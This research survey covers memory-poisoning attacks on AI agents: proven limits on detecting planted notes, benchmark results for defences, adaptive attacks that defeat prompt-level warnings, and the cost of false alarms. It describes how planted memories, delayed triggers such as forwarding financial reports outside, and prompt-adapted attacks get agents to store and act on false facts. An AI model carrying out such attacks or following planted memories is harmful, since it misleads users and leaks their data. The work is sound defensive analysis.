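*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) explains this limit for crowdsourcing, where a manager pays many people to rate items and only a fraction α of them are reliable. If α is below one half, an attacker can create a group of raters who behave exactly like the reliable ones but with the items shuffled. The manager can't tell from the ratings which group is honest, and can find out only by rating some items personally.

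With a smaller honest share, the attacker can support several false claims at once. If 10 of 40 notes on the spending limit are honest, the attacker can split the other 30 equally among three false figures, so that four figures have ten notes each. If any of the four could be true, a rule that ignores sources can't guarantee more than a one in four chance of picking the true one.

The assistant can avoid this problem by not treating its notes as interchangeable. It can count each source once, but this works only if false sources are hard to create, since symmetric reputation functions can't resist Sybil identities (many false identities controlled by one attacker). It can also give more weight to notes from someone with authority over the rule, or check one of the figures independently.

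### How much error a given share of false examples causes

An assistant may also learn a general rule from many records, such as which kinds of orders need approval. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that receives examples one at a time. With probability β, an attacker replaces the example with anything they like. The learner must produce a rule whose error rate on future cases is below e, both among cases where the right answer is yes and among cases where it is no. Kearns and Li prove that this is possible only if

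β < e / (1 + e)

For an error of 10%, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. The theorem holds for any learning method and any amount of data, under only mild conditions on the set of possible rules.

Their proof is another two-worlds argument. Suppose equipment always needs approval and makes up 90% of the orders that do. In the first world, the other 10% are software orders, and repairs need no approval. In the second world, repairs need approval and software doesn't. The log has 110 records of orders marked as needing approval:

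| Kind of order | Records | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 90 | genuine | genuine |
| Software | 10 | genuine | planted |
| Repairs | 10 | planted | genuine |

The attacker planted 10 of the 110 records, or 9.1%. Records of orders marked as not needing approval follow the same pattern, with office supplies in place of equipment, so the whole log is identical in both worlds. A longer log would have the same proportions. Any rule the assistant adopts for software and repairs has an error of at least 10% in one of the worlds.

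Half of the records about software and half of those about repairs are false. The bound is therefore the majority limit applied to a rare kind of order. The attacker controls only 9.1% of the log, but that is enough to equal the number of genuine records of one kind.

Rearranged, the formula means that a malicious share of β can force an error of β/(1 − β), which is 5.3% for β = 5% and 25% for β = 20%. Kearns and Li also show that for any finite set of rules, a search with enough examples achieves error e if β is below e/4, or 2.5% for an error of 10%. The number of examples needed grows rapidly as β approaches the upper limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, it is on the order of e/Δ² + d/Δ, where Δ is the distance below the limit and d measures how varied the possible rules are. For an error of 10%, the first term is 1,000 when β is one percentage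 point below the limit and 100,000 when it is a tenth of a point below.

Random mistakes do far less harm than adversarial ones. If labels flip by chance, many kinds of rules remain learnable at noise rates close to 50%, because the correct label is still more common on average. By contrast, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the noise rate as essentially a lower limit on the achievable error in several adversarial models.

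Here, a memory's "error" is the share of future orders the assistant handles wrongly after learning from past ones. It is not the probability that the assistant has the wrong spending limit, which depends on one or two notes. Error counts all orders equally, but an attacker would choose the most expensive ones.

The assistant could avoid the bound in this example by referring some orders to the director. The log's entries on software and repairs visibly conflict, so the assistant can refer those orders, which make up 10% of the total, and decide the rest correctly. Checked records or reliable source labels would also help, because the theorem assumes that planted examples carry no distinguishing mark.

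### The cost of false feedback

Some memories guide repeated choices, such as which supplier to use. Researchers call this a bandit problem. In each of T rounds, a learner chooses one of K options and sees only that option's result. Regret is the total value lost compared with always choosing the best option.

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, added an attacker who falsifies some of the results, as in click fraud or fake reviews. If results lie between 0 and 1, the total corruption is

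C = sum over all rounds of the largest change to any option's result

Standard methods try every option for a while and then drop those that look worse. A few false early results can make them drop the best option permanently. A new purchasing assistant would be especially vulnerable because it has few records of its own.

The algorithm that Lykouris and colleagues propose avoids this, but in its guarantee C multiplies the ordinary regret. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) gives a guarantee in which corruption instead adds a separate term of order KC to the regret expected without an attack. Its algorithm keeps trying every option occasionally and works in periods, each relying only on results from the one before. The periods tend to grow longer, so a burst of false results of a given size usually matters less later on,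 which isn't the case with a fixed half-life.

No algorithm can avoid a loss of order C, where C is the number of falsified results. Gupta and colleagues prove this with two suppliers, one who always delivers on time and one who never does. In each of the first 2C orders, the attacker tosses a coin and swaps the two suppliers' results if it lands heads. The records then look the same whichever supplier is better, so the assistant can only guess. If the attacker falsifies about 50 of the first 100 results, the assistant should expect to choose the wrong supplier about 50 times, even if it knows how many results are false.

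Some algorithms appear to beat this bound, but only when regret is calculated as if the falsified results were real. Gupta and colleagues consider that the wrong measure for fake reviews. It is also wrong for memory, because a false delivery record doesn't change the time the goods arrived.

According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), added regret proportional to C has become the standard benchmark. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, study options described by d features, with an attacker who sees each choice before falsifying its result. Under their algorithm, corruption adds regret of order dC, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. They also explain that rarely chosen options are good targets because many algorithms divide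 each result by the probability of choosing that option. If the assistant tries a supplier once in 50 orders, one false result about it counts 50 times.

These results are fairly reassuring for choices with regular feedback. If C stays fixed while the number of orders grows, the average loss per order shrinks towards zero. A developer can keep C small by taking delivery results from the company's own warehouse records instead of suppliers' emails. But the theory assumes that every choice produces some feedback, and company rules rarely produce any.

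### A short list and a few checked answers

Genuine data can still narrow down the possible answers when it is in the minority. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, prove this for the case where only a fraction α of the data is genuine and the rest can be anything. Their algorithm uses list-decodable learning, which means it returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. The list needs only about 1/α answers, because at most 1/α separate groups can each make up a share α of the data.

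For estimates of the average of data with standard deviation at most σ in every direction, the best answer on the list lies within a distance of order σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the truth, where α is the fraction of genuine data. With α = 1/4, that is about 2.9σ, ignoring constant factors. If at least 51% of the data are genuine, one answer is enough.

Greater accuracy requires a much longer list. In *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) show that for normally distributed data, achieving an error of ε takes a list whose length is exponential in log²(1/α)/ε². They also prove a matching lower bound. Halving the error therefore raises the length to its fourth power, so a list of 7 answers grows to about 2,400.

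A few verified examples can then select the right answer. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model, and expect about log m verified examples to be enough for a list of m answers. The number depends on m because each example is a random draw from the genuine data and may fit several answers. In some settings, one is enough.

The amount of checking needed varies a good deal with the task. In the crowdsourcing model of Steinhardt and colleagues, the manager's work doesn't grow with the number of items, but the manager must still provide on the order of 1,000 ratings or more to find the best tenth to within 0.1 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) shows that far fewer checks are needed when a fraction α of the people labelling examples never make mistakes. In that case, at most 2/α questions to an expert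 are enough, and one question is enough when α is about 40%.

A single answer from the expert can help a lot because it can also be used to check the labellers. Suppose 40 of 100 labellers are perfect, and the expert's answer shows that 30 of the others were wrong. Removing those 30 leaves 70 labellers, of whom 40, or 57%, are perfect, so the perfect labellers can win a majority vote. Removing sources this way is riskier for agent memory, because a source may be honest on one subject and lie on another.

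### Presenting rival memories and asking

An agent can apply these ideas by showing a person the rival memories instead of choosing between them itself. For the purchasing assistant, this could work as follows:

1. Code collects every note on the question and groups the notes by the value they give.
2. If every value leads to the same action, the assistant goes ahead. A $300 order needs no approval whether the limit is $5,000 or $50,000.
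3. Otherwise, the assistant shows the finance manager the competing values with their dates and origins, and asks for the current one through a channel that outsiders can't write to.
4. The software stores the answer as the manager's own statement and takes the rival notes out of use. Later notes from less trusted channels can't reopen the question.

Under the last rule, one answer from the manager sets the limit for every order until the manager changes it. Otherwise, an attacker could keep planting new figures until the manager stopped reading the questions carefully.

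A spending limit is easier than the statistical problem in one respect, because the manager can state it. One answer is enough however many values are on the list, so the assistant doesn't have to shorten the list first. Shortening it would require a guess about what share of the notes is honest. If at least 10 of 40 notes are honest and agree, at most four values can have enough support. If as few as one may be honest, the assistant has to keep every value.

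The procedure fails if the true value isn't in the store. When a planted note is the only one about the limit, nothing contradicts it, so the assistant has no reason to ask. High-stakes actions therefore need a check that doesn't depend on conflicting notes, such as requiring approval for any payment to an account mentioned only in an email.

### Which limits bind deployed agents

The exact figures from the learning theorems depend on worst-case assumptions. An attacker can reach the bound of Kearns and Li only by knowing the mix of orders, concentrating the false records on the right kinds and maintaining their share as the log grows. The proof that false feedback causes a loss of at least order C requires an attacker who falsifies about half of the early results, which a supplier could rarely do to a company's own delivery records. The very long lists are needed for precise averages in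 many dimensions, but not for facts such as an account number.

A targeted attack needs far fewer planted records. If an attacker cares only about software orders and the log holds ten genuine records of them, ten planted ones create a tie, even if the log also holds 100,000 records of other orders.

The two-worlds argument and the majority limit both apply directly to deployed agents. The two-worlds argument requires only one plausible false note. The majority limit applies once there are as many planted notes as true ones, so a single planted note is enough if the manager stated the rule only once. Better detectors or weights can't remove either limit if they use only the stored text. The agent needs a reliable origin label or an answer from the person who sets the rule, or the developer can keep the rule outside memory in a protected setting.

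## How the defences compare under adaptive attack and in ordinary use

The two-worlds argument applies to every defence that reads only stored text, but many real attacks are imperfect forgeries. Only tests can show how often a particular defence stops these attacks, and the results depend heavily on what the testers count.

### What attack success leaves out

*MemPoison* includes a control that rejects every update. Under this control, the attacker's answer appeared in 3.7% of cases, lower than with any real defence in the benchmark's main test. But the agent answered correctly only 2.2% of the time when a question depended on a legitimate update.

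An attack can also make a memory useless without producing the attacker's answer. Suppose planted notes push the manager's spending limit out of the retrieved set, so the purchasing assistant says it doesn't know the limit. This counts as a failed attack in the attack success rate. Karunanidhi therefore argues for reporting utility retained, along with how often a defence flags harmless text.

Refusals cause the same problem. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out that a defence can bring attack success close to zero by refusing most questions. Some of the papers it reviews report accuracy, which indirectly reflects refusals, but none reports the share of refusals. The attack success rate also doesn't measure severity, so overpaying $5 for a cable counts as much as sending $50,000 to the wrong account.

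Counting the attacks a defence prevents can mislead too. According to *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), a defence may stop the attacker's answer on some questions but introduce it on others, so the attack's overall success rate doesn't always fall.

Even the success rate has several definitions. Suppose an agent takes the attacker's action in 60 of 100 cases, but would have done so in 20 of those 60 without any attack. *MemPoison* would report 60%. Karamchandani and colleagues would subtract the 20 but still divide by 100, which gives 40%. *MemForm* would remove the 20 from both counts and report 40 out of 80, or 50%. Dash and colleagues use the term for the share of cases in which the poisoned entry reaches memory. For reasons like these, Karamchandani and colleagues decline to compare their rates with those from other papers.

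### Three levels of attack

*MemPoison* has 1,227 hand-checked cases, which its developers ran on ten models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, and three kinds of memory. The cases fall into three levels:

- Level 1: one record is harmful as it stands, such as a false notice that a company's server has moved to the attacker's address.
- Level 2: several records look harmless separately but mislead the agent when it reads them together.
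- Level 3: a record has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as an instruction to copy the month-end financial report to an outside address.

The table shows how often the agent followed the attacker, averaged over the models.

| Defence | Acts at | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% | 52% | 77% | 94% |
| Weights by source | Retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% | 94% |
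| Novelty filter | Admission | 41% | 20% | 54% | 94% |
| Sanitisation | Admission | 8% | 30% | 37% | 93% |
| Language-model judge | Admission | 12% | 22% | 19% | 94% |
| Consistency check | Admission | 5% | 23% | 28% | 94% |
| Novelty filter, consistency check and source weights | Both | 4% | 12% | 14% | 94% |

The source weights multiply a record's relevance score by a number that depends on its channel, such as 0.4 for tool results. They work mainly at level 2, where the attack needs several of the three records the agent retrieves, so keeping one out can stop it. A single poisoned record usually still got through, probably because the small stores held few competing records. The consistency check and the sanitiser do best at level 1, where the harm is visible in the text. At level 3 the harm depends on a later request, which no admission check has access to. None of these defences examines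 the agent's final answer or action, so the benchmark provides no evidence about checks at that stage.

The accuracy column probably understates how much the defences harm ordinary use. The consistency check and the novelty filter let the original harmless records into the store without checking them, so the column doesn't show how often these filters reject a legitimate update. For defences with adjustable thresholds, the developers aimed to keep 85% of clean memories in a calibration set, and so accepted losing about 15%.

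The consistency check also suits the benchmark's attacks better than it would suit false company rules. It gives a new record the risk score

r = 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u

Here a is the word overlap with a trusted record, s indicates a conflict between details such as email or web addresses, and u indicates words such as "update" or "replace". The check rejects records that score above 0.58. If a supplier sends a genuine notice of a new email address and a is 0.5, the notice scores 0.225 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.775, so the check rejects it as it would a forgery. A planted note that says "Orders up to $9,000 need no approval" contains no address and no update word. Unless the software treats the dollar amount as a conflicting detail, the note scores at most 0.45 and passes. The benchmark fixed its attacks in advance, so no attacker tried to exploit this weakness.

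Attack success also depends on the size of the store and how it is searched. In undefended tests with Mem0 and MemGPT, increasing the history from 50 to 500 records lowered attack success by 11 to 25 percentage points and clean accuracy by 1 to 8 points. With 500 records in Mem0, searching by embeddings alone instead of embeddings and keywords together reduced attack success from around 40% to about 21% and raised accuracy. Changing the search method helped about as much as some of the defences, so results from a small store with one retriever are a poor guide to how an assistant with months of notes will perform.

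### The same defences on another benchmark

*MemForm* tests some of the same defences against attacks on how memories form. Besides planting false records, these attacks change which genuine experiences the agent keeps or the order in which it condenses them. For example, a purchasing assistant that keeps only its records of small orders might conclude that no order needs approval.

On the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attacks succeeded in 58.8% of eligible cases on average without a defence. Sanitisation lowered this only to 58.5% and a language-model judge to 57.5%. In *MemPoison*, defences of the same two kinds cut the overall rate from 62.6% to 27.3% and 17.8% respectively. The difference makes sense, because when every record is genuine there is no poisoned text for these checks to detect.

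A-MemGuard, which compares memories with one another, did best with 50.6%. Nearly all of its gain came from attacks on the order of experiences, where the attacks' success rate fell from 56.8% to 21.4%. For attacks on which experiences the agent keeps, the rate rose slightly, from 68.9% to 69.9%. In those cases, the agent behaved correctly 96.2% of the time when it learned from the full set of experiences, compared with 28.8% when it learned from the attacker's selection. Keeping the original records may therefore protect an agent better than checking the ones that remain.

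These figures don't measure how easily an outsider could carry out such attacks, since the benchmark makes the changes itself. The benchmark's developers also had to adapt A-MemGuard to their setting. Claude Sonnet 5 was less susceptible to the attacks than DeepSeek, but the defences didn't fully protect it either.

### Planted memories in recent assistants

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied a weaker attacker, who controls only a document that the user asks the assistant about. The attacker wants the assistant to store a false memory about the user and act on it in a later conversation. They tested six models on 500 combinations of a document and a false preference or belief, and 200 combinations aimed at an agent's actions. They counted an attack as stored only if the saved memory kept the attacker's meaning.

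When the models controlled their own memory, they stored between 64.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 99.8% (GPT-5.5) of the false preferences and beliefs, and between 6.5% (Sonnet) and 97.0% (GPT-5.4) of the memories aimed at actions. A separate memory manager usually stored less because it had to pick up the planted claim from the conversation.

The results depended heavily on the strength of the attack. An earlier attack, which hides the false memory in an invented user review, got GPT-5.5 to store only 4.2% of the same preferences and beliefs. A developer who tested only that attack would have concluded the model was nearly safe.

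In later conversations on a related subject, a retrieved false memory affected 42% to 85% of the assistants' replies, depending on the model. It affected 60% to 89% of related agent tasks, but at most 17% of unrelated tasks. When a separate model chose which memories to retrieve, the full attack, from storage through retrieval to use, succeeded in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested the attack by hand on public web products. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude with Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22 of 25. The researchers chose these cases from attacks that had already worked in the main tests, so the figures don't estimate how often an attack would succeed on those products. Still, the products' own safeguards didn't reliably stop these attacks.

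### When the attacker adapts

Several defences in this study warn the model in its prompt. One uses instructions that an automatic search improved against attacks. Another combines simpler instructions with markers around all outside text. The table shows how often each model stored a false preference or belief. "Adapted" means the attacker had access to the defended prompt when preparing the attack.

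| Model | No defence | Optimised instructions | Same, adapted attack | Instructions and markers | Same, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
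| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 68.2% | 56.4% |

(The text of the paper gives 21.8% instead of 25.2% for DeepSeek.)

The optimised instructions seem to work very well against the original attack, but on Kimi, adapting the attack raised the storage rate from 6.2% to 64.6%. The markers held up much better than the instructions on Kimi but much worse on DeepSeek, so a developer who changes the model behind an assistant has to test its defences again.

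The zeros for Claude and Gemini are encouraging, but they don't prove that other attacks would fail. The adapted attack came from one search procedure, and in several tests it did worse than the original. With simple instructions alone, for example, Sonnet stored 21.0% of the memories under the original attack and 6.6% under the adapted one. An attacker could use whichever version works better, and a more thorough search might find a stronger one.

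With either the simple or the optimised instructions, the models could still save what a user directly asked them to remember. That test doesn't cover useful facts from outside text. A purchasing assistant, for example, could lose quotes and delivery dates if its instructions forbid storing them.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested scanners that search a document for the attack and remove it before the assistant reads the document. The best one scored above 0.96 for locating the planted text. Detectors that read a model's internal activity separated attacked documents from clean ones well, but they require access to the model's internals. A detector trained on one model did no better than chance on another unless the researchers first aligned the two models' internal representations. All these attacks were designed to make the assistant save something, so the results may not extend to a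 document that only states a false spending limit.

### The cost when nobody attacks

Most of the text an assistant handles is harmless, so even rare false alarms can matter. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured four defences without any attack. The test used the first 150 turns of five long conversations from LoCoMo, 255 questions about them, and three runs per defence. One small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ran both the agent and the defences that needed a language model.

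| Defence | Harmless items withheld | Change in accuracy | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for injection phrases | 0% of turns | +0.7 points | 0% |
| Origin check | 0% of turns | +0.8 points | 0% |
| Model check before storage | 0.4% of turns | +4.7 points | 1.5% |
| Model check at retrieval | 2.2% of judged memories | +0.6 points | 3.0% |
| All four | 0.4% of turns and 1.3% of judged memories | +4.7 points | 4.5% |

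No defence detectably lowered accuracy, but the 95% intervals extend 2.4 to 4.6 points or more on either side, so the test could easily miss a loss of one or two points. Bhowmik doesn't count the 4.7-point gain as a benefit. Blocking one turn changes what the memory system extracts from later ones, and accuracy on a single conversation moved by as much as 9 points even when the defence blocked nothing. The result for the origin check means little, because LoCoMo has no origin labels and the software treated every turn as the user's own.

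The retrieval check did more damage than its accuracy suggests. It withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of the questions. In an audit of 50 withheld memories, only two gave any reason for suspicion, and 26 were relevant to the question. Only three of those 26 losses turned a right answer into a wrong one, mostly because the remaining memories were enough to answer the question. But if a finance manager states a spending limit only once, no other memory can replace it. The check also judges each memory without seeing the question, so it tends to repeat its mistakes. It withheld each affected memory 2.4 times on average, and an assistant could lose the spending limit on every order.

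Comparisons like these need to use the same model with and without the defence. An earlier version of the study reported that the retrieval check reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, but the defended and undefended agents used different models. Changing the model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points.

The token figures depend on how an agent uses its memory. The check before storage runs once per turn, while the retrieval check runs once for every memory retrieved. A purchasing assistant that looks things up more often than it stores them would therefore spend relatively more tokens on the retrieval check. Larger losses of accuracy are also possible. Bhowmik cites a test on AgentDojo in which false alarms from a prompt-injection detector cut the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

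The choice of harmless traffic can hide false alarms altogether. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector whose false-alarm rate was originally measured on attacked sessions in which a defence had stopped the attack. In a follow-up with 13 models doing ordinary tasks, such as looking up a deadline and emailing the team, the detector flagged every session in which the agent recalled a memory before sending the email. Its input included the sequence of operations but not the recipient, so it couldn't distinguish a status update from a leak.

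### Comparing the families

The following table combines these results with those for the main defences from earlier sections.

| Defence family | What it needs to know | Attacker in the tests | Known cost | Proved limit on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text screens and sanitisers | Only the text, and sometimes existing notes | Mostly fixed attacks; rewording got past several screens | Up to 1.5% more tokens before storage; some harmless text lost | None |
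| Warnings and markers in the prompt | Which text came from outside | Attacks adapted to the prompt | Direct requests to save still work; loss of useful outside facts not measured | None |
| Trust weights in ranking (Aegis) | Correct channel labels | Plain false statements, not optimised | Every answer lost to retrieval when all the evidence was untrusted | None |
| Trust-limited belief updates (Nous) | Correct source reliabilities | One false value, repeated up to 50 times | Accuracy fell from 100% to 54% when corrections came through a low-trust channel | Only for repeating one value below the trust threshold |
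| Origin labels with a release rule (TMA-NM) | Correct labels and which sources are independent | Laundering and compromised sources | A question to the user when two trusted sources are missing | Yes, for actions, if the labels are correct |
| Comparison between memories (A-MemGuard) | Enough sound memories | Several attacks, including a forged consensus | Accuracy fell by up to 11.7 points | None |
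| Votes over random subsets (SMSR) | The most poisoned entries the pool can hold | Plausible false notes with valid signatures | Five answers per question; accuracy fell from 90% to 85% in a small test | Yes; 10.4% for one poisoned entry in 20, if three of five answers must agree |
| Track records (influence limiter) | Which past claims proved true | Not tested on agent memory | Little influence for honest newcomers | Yes, on total prediction error |

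We can't rank these families by their percentages, because each percentage comes from a different attack, model and store. The figures for SMSR and Nous come from small invented or simulated tests. SMSR's proved limit holds for other models, but its measured loss of accuracy may not carry over to a larger store. The results for prompt warnings are a reason not to rely on any single model.

A fair comparison would give each defence a copy of the same large store and let the attacker adapt to each defence. The store would need to include true facts that arrived by email and rules that someone stated only once, since several of these defences are most likely to lose such entries. The testers would report attack success, refusals and accuracy with and without the attack, and count how many legitimate updates each defence rejected.
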